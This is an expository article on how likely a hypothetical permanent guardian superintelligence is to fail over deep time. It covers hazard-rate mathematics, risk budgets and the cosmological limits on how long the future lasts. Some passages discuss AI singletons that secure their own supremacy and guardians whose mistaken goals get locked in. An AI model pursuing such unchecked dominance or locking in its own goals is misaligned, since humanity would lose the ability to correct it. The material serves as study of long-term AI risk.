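# The cumulative failure probability of a permanent guardian superintelligence over deep time

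## What a permanent guardian is and what counts as its failure

A permanent guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, whose task is to protect humanity from extinction and comparable disasters for as long as the universe allows. Writers on the long-term future have sketched several such systems since the early 2000s, mostly as a response to other dangers such as engineered plagues, nuclear war and badly designed AI. But the guardian could also break, pursue the wrong goal or meet something stronger than itself. It would have to avoid all of these failures for far longer than any machine or institution has lasted, and a chance of failure that seems negligible in one century can approach certainty over enough centuries. How quickly would that chance have to fall for the guardian to last, and what could make it fall?

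### The proposal and its versions

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including original scientific work, sound judgment and dealing with people. A chess computer is too narrow to qualify. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they aren't integrated enough to be one intellect and do worse than individual humans at many tasks.

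Bostrom argued that such a machine could help humanity reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives first, humanity still has to survive that, but may then have help with the other risks. The argument concerns the order of inventions and doesn't address how long the help would last.

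The concept of a singleton describes how a guardian could be permanent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else were powerful enough to thwart it. The machine could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else alone, so people might hardly notice it in daily life. A singleton could stop arms races that separate states cannot stop, and Bostrom thought that it might be "perpetually stable". He also noted that when one state goes bad, others may overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants, but none of this can happen to a bad singleton.

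*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a more technical case for long duration. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Such an institution would stop only if an outside force stopped it or its own values required it to. The outside limits the paper lists are alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources, and any physical event that disrupts the whole universe. The paper claims that such institutions are feasible, but not that they are likely, and it assumes that most of the world's economic and military power would support the institution at the start.

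The versions of the proposal differ most in when the guardian is supposed to stop. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) wanted a temporary one. His "AI Nanny" would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The aim was to delay the Singularity, the expected runaway growth of machine intelligence. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a permanent version that would hold the Singularity off forever.

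The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list of possible futures drawn up by the physicist Max Tegmark, includes a "Gatekeeper" that is permanent from the outset. This superintelligence's only goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible, and technological progress is permanently blocked. Its job is narrower than a full guardian's because its goal doesn't cover threats such as asteroids or plagues. The list also includes a "Protector God", a nearly all-powerful AI that intervenes unseen to maximise human happiness while people keep their feeling of control. It is closer to a full guardian and also has no set end date.

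Limiting how long the machine operates may not make it easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel disagreed. He thought the really hard problem was keeping goals fixed while a system radically improves itself, and his nanny would not radically improve itself. That reply applies much less to a permanent guardian, which would have to meet unfamiliar threats for millions of years. It is hard to see how it could do that without ever changing itself substantially.

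Bostrom's more recent work does not settle how long a guardian would last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and judged the timing by the interests of people who already exist. In a note to the online version, he said he had also planned an analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had left it for future work that might never get done.

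### Existential catastrophe and existential security

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples that don't involve extinction. In one, a collapse ruins the environment so thoroughly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, a "world in chains", a global totalitarian regime keeps people in extremely constrained lives with no way out.

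Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorted existential risks into four classes. He built them around technological maturity, the stage at which productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum:

- human extinction before maturity;
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets there;
- flawed realisation, where humanity gets there in a way that is dismally and irreparably wrong;
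- subsequent ruination, where humanity gets there in good order and loses its prospects afterwards.

The breakdown of a well-made guardian would usually count as subsequent ruination. Bostrom thought this class might have a very low probability, for three reasons: self-sustaining space colonies would protect humanity from a disaster on one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a superintelligent civilisation would be better at foreseeing problems. He suspected that the main remaining danger was an encounter with hostile intelligence from outside. Even if these reasons make the risk low, it may still be too high over a billion years.

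A guardian might also be the catastrophe itself. Bostrom mentioned a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one route to permanent stagnation, and the Gatekeeper comes close to that description. How close depends on how far below technological maturity it freezes technology.

Existential security is Ord's term for a state in which existential risk is low, though not necessarily zero, and stays low. "Stays low" can be read in two ways. Under the falling-risk reading, which Ord's own explanation mostly follows, the risk per century keeps trending downwards indefinitely, though it may occasionally rise. Under the steady-risk reading, the risk drops to an extremely low level and remains roughly there. A steady risk is tolerable only if the future has an end. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years, but over an endless future it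 makes failure certain. A falling risk can leave a real chance of never failing at all if it falls fast enough. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds for expecting such a fall.

### Measuring risk over time

A drinking glass in a busy kitchen might have a 10% chance of breaking in any year that it starts unbroken. That 10% is its hazard rate, the probability of failure in a period given survival to the start of that period. The glass's survival probability would be 90% over one year, 81% over two (0.9 × 0.9) and about 35% over ten. The cumulative failure probability is one minus the survival probability, or about 65% after ten years.

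The total hazard is the sum of the hazard rates over a span, here 10 × 0.1 = 1 after ten years and 2 after twenty. It is not itself a probability, so it can exceed 1. Writing h₁, h₂ and so on for the hazard rates in successive periods, and H for their sum, the survival probability over n periods is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ) ≈ e^(−H)

The approximation is good when each hazard rate is small. For the glass, it gives 37% after ten years instead of 35%. For a sturdier glass with a hazard rate of 1% a year, the two figures differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point after a hundred years. Hazard rates can also change over time. An old car is more likely to break down this year than a new one, while a guardian that improved with time would have a falling hazard rate.

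With a century as the unit of time, three spans matter most for a guardian:

- A million years is 10,000 centuries. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about this long left if it lasted as long as a typical species.
- A billion years is 10 million centuries, roughly the time for which Bostrom expected the Earth to remain habitable.
- A hundred trillion years is a trillion centuries, a rough figure for when the last ordinary stars burn out.

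A guardian with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 per century, a figure invented for illustration, has a cumulative failure probability of about 0.2% over the two centuries of Goertzel's nanny. Over a million years, its total hazard is 10 and its survival probability is about 1 in 22,000. A guardian reliable enough for a temporary role can therefore be almost certain to fail in a permanent one.

A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, while a transition risk comes from a change and doesn't depend on how long the change takes. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risks "step risks". Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. Without any effort at deflection, an impact by 2030 is more probable than an impact by 2029 because there is one more year in which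 it could happen. The arrival of advanced AI is the usual example of a transition risk. A guardian faces state risks for as long as it exists, and transition risks at events such as its first activation, each upgrade, and any handover to a successor. Its total hazard is the sum of the state risks over the centuries plus the sum of the transition risks over the changes, and the second sum stops growing if the changes stop.

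### Which events count as guardian failure

A guardian failure is an event after which the guardian no longer protects humanity and cannot be restored. A lapse does not count if someone, or the guardian itself, repairs it before an existential catastrophe happens. The protection has to last, but the machine providing it can change, so it is not a failure if Goertzel's nanny hands control to a successor that protects humanity equally well. Four harder cases clarify this definition.

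Suppose that the guardian goes down for a day and then restarts. This is a lapse, not a failure, unless something irreparable happens during that day. If a plague escapes that the guardian would have caught, and everyone dies of it, the outage was a failure because restarting the guardian can't help anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is one outage per century, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of coinciding with a lethal threat. Counting every outage as a failure would give 10,000 failures in a million years. Under the definition above, the chance of even one failure in that time is about 1%.

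Losing half its copies is not a failure for the guardian either, as long as the remaining copies still protect humanity. A guardian with millions of copies might lose some every day. Losing half raises the hazard rate until the survivors have rebuilt, or permanently if they cannot.

A mistaken goal, perfectly preserved, does count as a failure if it leads to an existential catastrophe or locks one in, even if the guardian still runs to specification. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a superintelligence that brings about a false utopia, a state that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise treated stable institutions with poorly chosen and inflexible values as a possible existential risk. Reliability makes this kind of failure worse, because whatever protects the goal from corruption also protects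 the mistake. If people can still correct the goal, and do so in time, the mistake was only a lapse. For this sort of reason, Goertzel's nanny was to stay open to suggestions that it had misread its goals.

A goal that is wrong from the start counts as a transition risk, which arises only once, at activation. If its probability is 10%, again an invented figure, the guardian's chance of lasting cannot exceed 90%, however safe later centuries are. This kind of failure is also the hardest to recognise, because someone has to judge what humanity has lost, and people may disagree about that.

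In the remaining case, the guardian works flawlessly but humanity is destroyed by something no guardian could have stopped. Bostrom gave the example of a vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of empty space itself, which might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. Such events count as failures under the definition because they permanently end the guardian's protection of humanity, though one could reasonably exclude them when rating its engineering. The heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, does not count as a failure. It marks the end of the period over which one adds up the hazard. Bostrom called a future that ends there, after humanity has fulfilled a reasonably large part of its potential, an existential success.

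A guardian's estimated chance of survival can depend almost entirely on whether unstoppable events count as failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the guardian's own malfunctions have a hazard rate of one in a billion per century, and unstoppable events one in a million. Over a billion years, malfunctions alone give a total hazard of 0.01 and a 99% chance of survival. Including unstoppable events raises the total hazard to 10.01 and lowers the chance of survival to about 1 in 22,000, which better engineering of the guardian would barely change.

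## Why constant risk ends in failure and how fast risk must fall

If the risk stays constant, failure is certain over an endless future. A falling risk leaves a chance of never failing only if it falls fast enough. Both results follow from the formula for the survival probability, which also determines how fast is fast enough.

### What a constant hazard rate does

If the hazard rate h is the same in every century, the probability of surviving n centuries is (1 − h)ⁿ. Each century multiplies that probability by the same number below 1, so it approaches zero as n grows.

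At a constant risk of 1% per century, the survival probability halves about every 69 centuries. It falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 centuries and to about 2 in 10⁴⁴ after a million years. The average survival time at a constant risk of h per century is 1/h centuries, so at 1% humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord uses the same rate and puts this average at just 5% of the time humanity has already survived.

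A smaller constant h delays failure but does not prevent it. The survival probability halves roughly every 0.69/h centuries, so at a risk of one in a billion per century, each halving takes about 69 billion years. Over an endless future, the probability still halves infinitely many times and so approaches zero. Thorstad points out in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even in a finite future of a billion years, almost any constant risk per century pushes the cumulative risk very close to one.

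Engineering may not be able to remove the constant part of the hazard altogether. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, doubt that any finite treatment could protect a single being from every random event. Their deliberately absurd example is a person's head spontaneously quantum-tunnelling away from the body. They propose a growing number of copies as a way round this. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, makes a similar point about disasters that destroy everything at once, such as a giant comet. If such a disaster has a constant yearly probability ε, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, whatever else improves.

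### The condition for lasting for ever

Now let the hazard rate differ from century to century. The survival probability over n centuries is the product from the previous section:

Pₙ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Pₙ never increases as n grows and cannot go below zero, so it converges to a limit, which is the chance of never failing. If every hazard rate is below 1, this limit is positive exactly when the total hazard h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. The proof has two halves and uses Hₙ to denote the total hazard of the first n centuries.

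*If the total is infinite, failure is certain.* For any h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h), because the straight line 1 − h touches the curve e^(−h) at h = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Multiplying these inequalities together for n centuries gives

Pₙ ≤ e^(−Hₙ)

If Hₙ grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and takes Pₙ with it.

*If the total is finite, there is some chance of never failing.* To fail in century n, the guardian must first reach it and then fail there, so the probability of this is Pₙ₋₁ × hₙ, which is at most hₙ. Adding up over the centuries, the cumulative failure probability is at most Hₙ, and so

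Pₙ ≥ 1 − Hₙ

This inequality shows that the guardian has a positive chance of never failing when the total hazard is below 1. When the total is larger, say 10, the inequality only puts the survival probability above a negative number. But if the total is finite, the hazard still to come shrinks toward zero, so after some century it adds up to less than a half. A guardian that survives through that century has at least an even chance of never failing. Its chance of surviving that long is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. The overall chance of never failing is the product of these two chances, so it is positive as well.

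A single century in which failure is certain would ruin any guardian, even if all other centuries were perfectly safe. The proviso that every hazard rate is below 1 rules out such a century, but the product can still reach zero. PlanetMath's *infinite product of differences* states more generally that the product is zero whenever the sum diverges, even though no factor is zero.

This can be checked by hand with two hypothetical guardians whose hazard rates are deliberately high. The first has hazard rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive centuries. Its probability of surviving n centuries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(n + 1). That is 1% after 99 centuries, and it continues to fall towards zero. The second guardian has the squares of those rates, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Its probability of surviving n centuries is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which is 75% after the first century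 and never drops below 50%.

The calculation holds even if the centuries are not independent, because each hazard rate is conditional on survival so far, and conditional probabilities can always be multiplied in this way. Eubanks defines his yearly survival probabilities the same way.

Suppose there is an even chance that the builders left a hidden flaw in the guardian. A flawed guardian has a 10% chance of failing each century, and a sound one never fails. The centuries are not independent, because surviving one is evidence that the flaw is absent. The hazard rate falls from 5% in the first century to 4.7% in the second and less than 3 in a million after a hundred. The probability of surviving every century settles at 50%, which is the chance that the guardian was sound to begin with. A falling hazard rate can therefore reflect growing evidence that the guardian is sound, even if the guardian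 itself never changes.

### Which hazard paths fall fast enough

The table applies the condition to seven hazard paths, where t is the century number, c sets the scale of the hazard and ln is the natural logarithm. The two paths with logarithms start at t = 2 because ln 1 is zero. The last column uses c = 1% as an illustration.

| Hazard rate in century t | Total hazard after n centuries | Chance of never failing, with c = 1% |
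|---|---|---|
| c (constant) | cn, grows without limit | zero |
| c/t^a, with a between 0 and 1 | about cn^(1−a)/(1−a), grows without limit | zero |
| c/t | about c ln n, grows without limit | zero |
| c/(t ln t) | about c ln ln n, grows without limit | zero |
| c/(t (ln t)²) | approaches about 2.1c | 97.9% |
| c/t^a, with a above 1 | approaches a limit, about 1.64c for a = 2 | 98.4% for a = 2 |
| c × r^(t−1), with r between 0 and 1 (exponential decline) | approaches c/(1 − r), or 2c for r = ½ | 98.0% for r = ½ |

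The exponential row is the easiest to add up. A hazard of 1% that halves every century totals 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%, because each term closes half of the remaining gap to 2%. In Ord's own example, the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, so the total is 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 10%. This is why he could put the chance of never suffering the catastrophe above 90%.

For the slower paths, we can add up the hazard over each doubling of the guardian's age. The stretch from century 2ᵏ to century 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 contains 2ᵏ centuries. On the path c/t, each of these centuries has a hazard rate above c/2ᵏ⁺¹, so together they contribute more than c/2. There are infinitely many doublings, so the total is infinite. On the path c/t², each century in the stretch has a hazard rate of at most c/4ᵏ, so together they contribute at most c/2ᵏ. This bound halves with each doubling, so the total is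 at most 2c.

The same method applies to the two rows with logarithms. On the path c/(t ln t), the k-th doubling contributes roughly c/k. Summing c/k over all doublings is the c/t problem again, so the total is infinite. If the logarithm is squared, the k-th doubling contributes roughly 1.4c/k², and the total is finite.

According to Sandberg and Armstrong, a hazard rate proportional to 1/t^α has a bounded total if α is above 1 and an unbounded one if α equals 1. A hazard rate that only halves each time the guardian's age doubles therefore falls too slowly. If the rate never rises and each doubling of age cuts it to 49% or less of what it was, the total is finite. If that ratio instead rises towards one half, as it does in both logarithmic rows, the total can be finite or infinite, depending on how quickly the ratio approaches one half.

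There is also no slowest decline in risk that still leaves a chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong noticed this about the number of backup copies. If a schedule of copying gives some chance of lasting forever, repeating one of its steps slows the growth and leaves a smaller chance that is still above zero. A stronger result holds for hazard rates. If a path has a finite total hazard, dividing each century's hazard rate by the square root of all the hazard from that century onwards gives a new path. The new path's total is still finite, even though its rates exceed the old ones by a factor that grows without limit.

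Failure is certain on the paths c/t and c/(t ln t) only if the future has no end, so the zeros in the table can make these paths near the boundary look too bleak. On the path c/t with c = 1%, a guardian of any age has about a 99.3% chance of reaching twice that age. The total hazard reaches 1 only after about 10⁴³ centuries, so a path like this could be acceptable if the future is finite. On the path c/(t ln t), the total grows even more slowly and reaches 1 after a number of centuries that would take more than 10⁴² digits to write down.

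### Years at risk

Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if its product stays above zero, and he gives a convenient way to compare such sequences. Let p be the chance of surviving the first year, and let the chance of surviving year t, for something that has lasted until then, be p raised to the power b^(t−1), where b is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The smaller b is, the faster the risk declines. Multiplying the yearly chances adds the exponents:

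p × p^b × p^(b²) × … = p^(1 + b + b² + …) = p^(1/(1−b))

He calls the exponent 1/(1 − b) the "years at risk". It is the number of years at the original risk that would be as dangerous as the whole endless future at declining risk. With b = 0.6 it is 2.5 years, so if the first year's risk is 1%, the chance of lasting for ever is 0.99^2.5, or about 97.5%.

The unit can also be a century. A hazard rate that halves every century corresponds closely to b = 0.5 and 2 centuries at risk, and Ord's example corresponds closely to b = 0.9 and 10 centuries at risk.

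For any survivable sequence, even one in which risk doesn't decline exponentially, the number of years at risk is the logarithm of the chance of lasting for ever divided by the logarithm of the chance of surviving the first year. Eubanks works this out for a family of sequences in which risk falls more slowly, where the chance of surviving year n is exp(−c/n^(1+ε)), with ε above zero. For ε = 1 there are about 1.64 years at risk, and the number grows at least as fast as 1/ε as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 it is about 100, so a first-year risk of 1% leaves only a 36% chance of lasting for ever. At ε = 0.001 it is about 1,000, and the same first-year risk leaves a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

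Years at risk measure how long the danger effectively lasts, not how severe it is at the start. A guardian with a 50% chance of failing in its first century and 2.5 centuries at risk has only about an 18% chance of never failing. The calculation also gives no reason to expect a particular value of b. Eubanks uses it to show that surviving indefinitely is mathematically possible, which is a much weaker claim than that anything could actually do it.

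### The same condition in continuous time

Economists usually treat time as continuous, so that the hazard rate can change from moment to moment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this form in a model of how technological development affects the chance of catastrophe. They write δ for the hazard rate, and the probability that civilisation survives to time t is

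S(t) = e^(−∫δ ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

The integral is the area under the curve of the hazard rate, which they call cumulative risk. It replaces the total hazard in their condition, so long-run survival is possible if and only if cumulative risk is finite. The exponential formula is exact here because the hazard acts continuously on the remaining chance of survival. A 1% chance of failure per century corresponds to a continuous rate of about 1.005% per century.

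Their hazard rate covers only human-caused catastrophes, so what they call survival could still end in a natural disaster. A guardian's total hazard has to include both kinds of catastrophe.

In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is always positive. If technology permanently stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant, so cumulative risk becomes infinite and survival is impossible. This is a problem for Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which would permanently block technological progress. Its defenders would have to show that the risk could keep falling for some other reason.

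### Three claims about falling risk

Optimism about a guardian's long-term prospects can rest on the claim that its hazard rate falls, that the rate tends to zero, or that its total hazard over all time is finite. These claims are easy to confuse, but the guardian has a chance of lasting forever only if its total hazard is finite.

A hazard rate can fall for ever without getting close to zero. Suppose it starts at 1% per century and falls gradually towards a hazard floor of 0.1%, a positive level below which it never drops. The total hazard still grows by at least 0.1 every hundred centuries, so the guardian is certain to fail eventually. Evidence that a guardian has become safer, even a thousand times safer, therefore doesn't settle whether it could last indefinitely. That would also require some reason to think its hazard rate has no floor.

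A hazard rate that tends to zero may still fall too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example, though they use it to make a different point. Technology raises the hazard rate in proportion to (1 + t)ᵏ while safety policy lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). Someone living in a world with k = 0.5 or k = 1.5 would see risk falling towards zero. With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. With k = 1.5, technology advances faster, so cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

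For the total to be finite, the hazard rate per century must approach zero, since otherwise the sum would grow without limit. But the rate need not fall every century. The hazard could be zero in most centuries and jump to 1%, a quarter of 1%, a ninth of 1% and so on in centuries 10, 100, 1,000 and later powers of ten. The total would be about 1.6%, even though the danger keeps returning. This fits Ord's description of existential security, which allows for occasional rises. In continuous time, the peaks need not even get lower, provided that they become brief enough. That may be why Trammell and Aschenbrenner say only that the world must "roughly" be on track to grow ever safer.

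Even when the total hazard H is finite, a guardian's chance of never failing depends on how large H is. The two inequalities in the proof show that this chance lies between 1 − H and e^(−H). If H is 2%, both bounds are about 98%. If H is 10, the chance is less than 0.005%, so failure is practically certain even though the total is finite.

If the hazard rate declines exponentially, the total hazard is always finite, but it can still be large. It depends on the starting rate and the half-life, the time the rate takes to halve. A guardian that starts at 1% per century with a half-life of one century has a 98% chance of never failing. With a half-life of 1,000 centuries, the total hazard is about 14 and the chance of never failing is about 1 in 2 million. Raising that chance to 98% with the longer half-life would require a starting hazard rate of about 1 in 72,000 per century.

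## How low the risk must be when the future is finite

If the guardian's future is finite, its hazard rate no longer has to approach zero. A constant rate is acceptable if the rate per century, multiplied by the number of centuries ahead, is small. The highest acceptable rate depends on the total chance of failure one accepts and on how long the future lasts, which physicists have not settled.

### Setting a risk budget

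A risk budget is the largest cumulative failure probability one is willing to accept over a stated span. Suppose that the budget is 10%, the span is n centuries, and the hazard rate h is the same in all of them. The survival probability is about e^(−hn), and it has to be at least 90%. Taking logarithms gives

h ≤ −ln(1 − 0.1)/n ≈ 0.105/n

A different budget would replace 0.1 in the formula. The numerator, −ln(1 − budget), is the total hazard the budget allows, called B below. When the budget is small, B is almost equal to it, so dividing the budget by the number of centuries gives a good estimate of the hazard allowed per century.

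| Span | Highest constant hazard per century, 1% budget | 10% budget | 50% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million years (10⁴ centuries) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A billion years (10⁷ centuries) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A hundred trillion years (10¹² centuries) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The allowed hazard rate depends much more on the time span than on the total risk accepted. Accepting a 50% chance of failure instead of 10% raises the allowed rate less than sevenfold, while going from a million years to a billion cuts it by a factor of a thousand. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. That is roughly ten times the rate allowed for a 10% chance of failure over a million years, and about a billion times the rate allowed over a hundred trillion years.

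One-off risks count against the same budget. A 5% chance that the guardian starts with a disastrous goal uses up 0.051 of the 0.105, so every constant rate in the 10% column has to be roughly halved.

### When the habitable future might end

The earliest possible end points come from the fate of the Earth. Citing Wikipedia, *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that changes in the Sun will kill all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including every plant and animal) in 1 to 2 billion years, and that the Sun will consume the Earth in 7 to 8 billion. A guardian that can take people to other stars would not have to stop at either date, and the paper argues that a few million years would be more than enough time to get there. Tegmark's Gatekeeper might have to stop. The paper also points out that an institution that halts technological progress too early could be unable to leave the Earth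 before it becomes uninhabitable.

Later, the expansion of space puts other galaxies out of reach. Drawing on work by Ord, *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in about 150 billion years travel will be possible only to a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. The physicists Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that by roughly the same time, expansion will have stretched light from everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of more than 5,000, and that after a little over 2 trillion years nobody will be able to detect that light. Expansion therefore limits the energy and material that a guardian could ever collect, though it doesn't make the galaxies still within reach uninhabitable.

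The stars in those galaxies also burn out. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) estimated in *Time without end* that the longest-lived small stars run out of hydrogen and go cold within about 10¹⁴ years, the hundred trillion years of the table above. The date is rough because stars that form later would last somewhat longer. A civilisation could also outlast the stars by living on stored energy or on what the dead stars still contain. Dyson estimated that passing stars would pull a planet like the Earth away from its sun in about 10¹⁵ years, and that most stars would escape from their galaxies in about 10¹⁹ years.

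Matter itself may not last. If protons are unstable, all ordinary matter will eventually turn into radiation, but experiments have only shown that the proton's lifetime exceeds a certain minimum. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) proposes a limit that doesn't depend on proton decay as a separate process. Physicists generally expect black holes to evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, and the paper calculates that spacetime curvature produces similar radiation around any massive object, even one without a black hole's event horizon. Neutron stars would then last at most about 10⁶⁸ years and white dwarfs about 10⁷⁸. The paper cites an earlier argument that white dwarfs could last up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years if protons never decay.

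A guardian could last longer than 10⁶⁸ years, because the calculated lifetime grows as density falls. Something as dense as water would last about 10⁹⁰ years. Falcke and colleagues call their timescales theoretical upper limits, since other processes could destroy an object sooner. They also acknowledge that nobody has observed the effect and that there is little hope of ever observing it in large objects. If they are right, though, the future is finite for anything made of matter. Sandberg and Armstrong regard the instability of matter that can store information as the ultimate risk shared by all backup copies.

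Everything so far assumes that the universe keeps expanding. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) argues that it probably won't. Data from two large galaxy surveys, the Dark Energy Survey and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, show signs that dark energy, whatever is making the expansion accelerate, changes over time. The paper explains this with a hypothetical, extremely light particle called an axion and a cosmological constant, which is a fixed energy of empty space. In the best fit to the data, the constant is negative, so expansion would stop in about 11 billion years and the universe would end in a Big Crunch about 20 billion years from now.

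The date is much less certain than its precision suggests. The crunch moves to about 26 billion years from now if the model's parameters take their average values instead of the best-fitting ones. The data also fit a constant of exactly zero, which would let the universe expand for ever. Luu and colleagues stress that both the survey results and their model still need confirmation.

The possibility of collapse does not depend on these surveys, however. *The Fate of the Accelerating Universe* had already pointed out that a negative cosmological constant too small to detect would eventually cause a collapse, and *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* found that many models of dark energy remain viable with such a constant added. Humanity could not escape a Big Crunch by moving elsewhere. Dyson thought that digging deep into the Earth would gain only a few million years, though he wondered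 whether a future technology could break open a collapsing universe.

The next table gives the constant hazard that a 10% budget would allow if the span ended at each of these events instead of at heat death.

| Possible end point | Years from now | Highest constant hazard per century |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth loses its complex life | 1–2 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| The Sun consumes the Earth | 7–8 billion | about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
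| Big Crunch, if the constant is negative | about 20 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All but the nearest galaxies become unreachable | about 150 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The last small stars go cold | about 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Neutron stars evaporate | at most about 10⁶⁸ | 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| White dwarfs evaporate | at most about 10⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁷⁷ |

If a Big Crunch were certain, a guardian could have a hazard rate 5,000 times higher than if it had to last until the stars go cold. A merely possible crunch allows a much smaller increase. Suppose there is an even chance of a crunch in 20 billion years, and that otherwise the future lasts a hundred trillion. To keep the total chance of failure at 10%, the guardian must fail in no more than 20% of the long futures, since it will hardly ever fail in the short ones. That only doubles the allowed hazard rate, to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. With a 10% limit on failure, the long future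 stops constraining the hazard rate only when the crunch is at least about 90% likely.

### Could computation go on for ever?

Dyson argued that life and communication could continue for ever on a finite store of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. His argument requires consciousness to depend on structure rather than on a particular material, so that living things could move into colder and colder bodies.

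Krauss and Starkman set out Dyson's reasoning before criticising it. Dyson assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. It would use only a quarter of the power, because it would do half as much per second and each act would take half the energy. A colder creature therefore gets more thought from each unit of energy. But the power it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square, so below some temperature it can't get rid of its heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and radiating heat all of the time.

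Whether this works depends on the same kind of sum as a guardian's total hazard. If the temperature falls as 1/tᵖ and the fraction of time spent awake falls in proportion to the temperature, the creature's thought per century falls as 1/t²ᵖ and its energy use per century as 1/t³ᵖ. Such sums are finite only when the exponent is above 1, so the creature gets an infinite amount of thought from a finite amount of energy if p is above 1/3 and no more than 1/2. With p = 0.4, for example, the exponents are 0.8 for thought and 1.2 for energy.

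Krauss and Starkman's first objection is that the expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating. If a positive cosmological constant causes this, space has a permanent background temperature. Life could not stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration, so a finite store of energy would support only a finite amount of thought. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing a later text by Dyson, agrees that the scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

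Krauss and Starkman also argue that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands for ever. A sleeping creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. If the clock is made of a finite amount of matter, it will eventually break, and nobody would be awake to repair it. They add that a finite system has only finitely many states, so it would eventually have to repeat itself or erase memories, and erasing memories uses energy. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson replied that his core argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones. Krauss and Starkman leave one way out, the creation of new universes, but consider it far more speculative than the rest of their argument.

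The broken alarm clock is the most serious of these objections for a guardian, because it would remain even if energy were unlimited. If a machine built from a limited number of parts always has at least some fixed chance per year of breaking beyond repair, its hazard rate has a floor, and it is certain to fail in an endless future. Hibernation makes this worse, because any hazard that can strike a sleeping guardian keeps accumulating while little thinking gets done. With p = 0.4, total thought grows only as the fifth root of time, so the guardian must last 32 times as long to double it.

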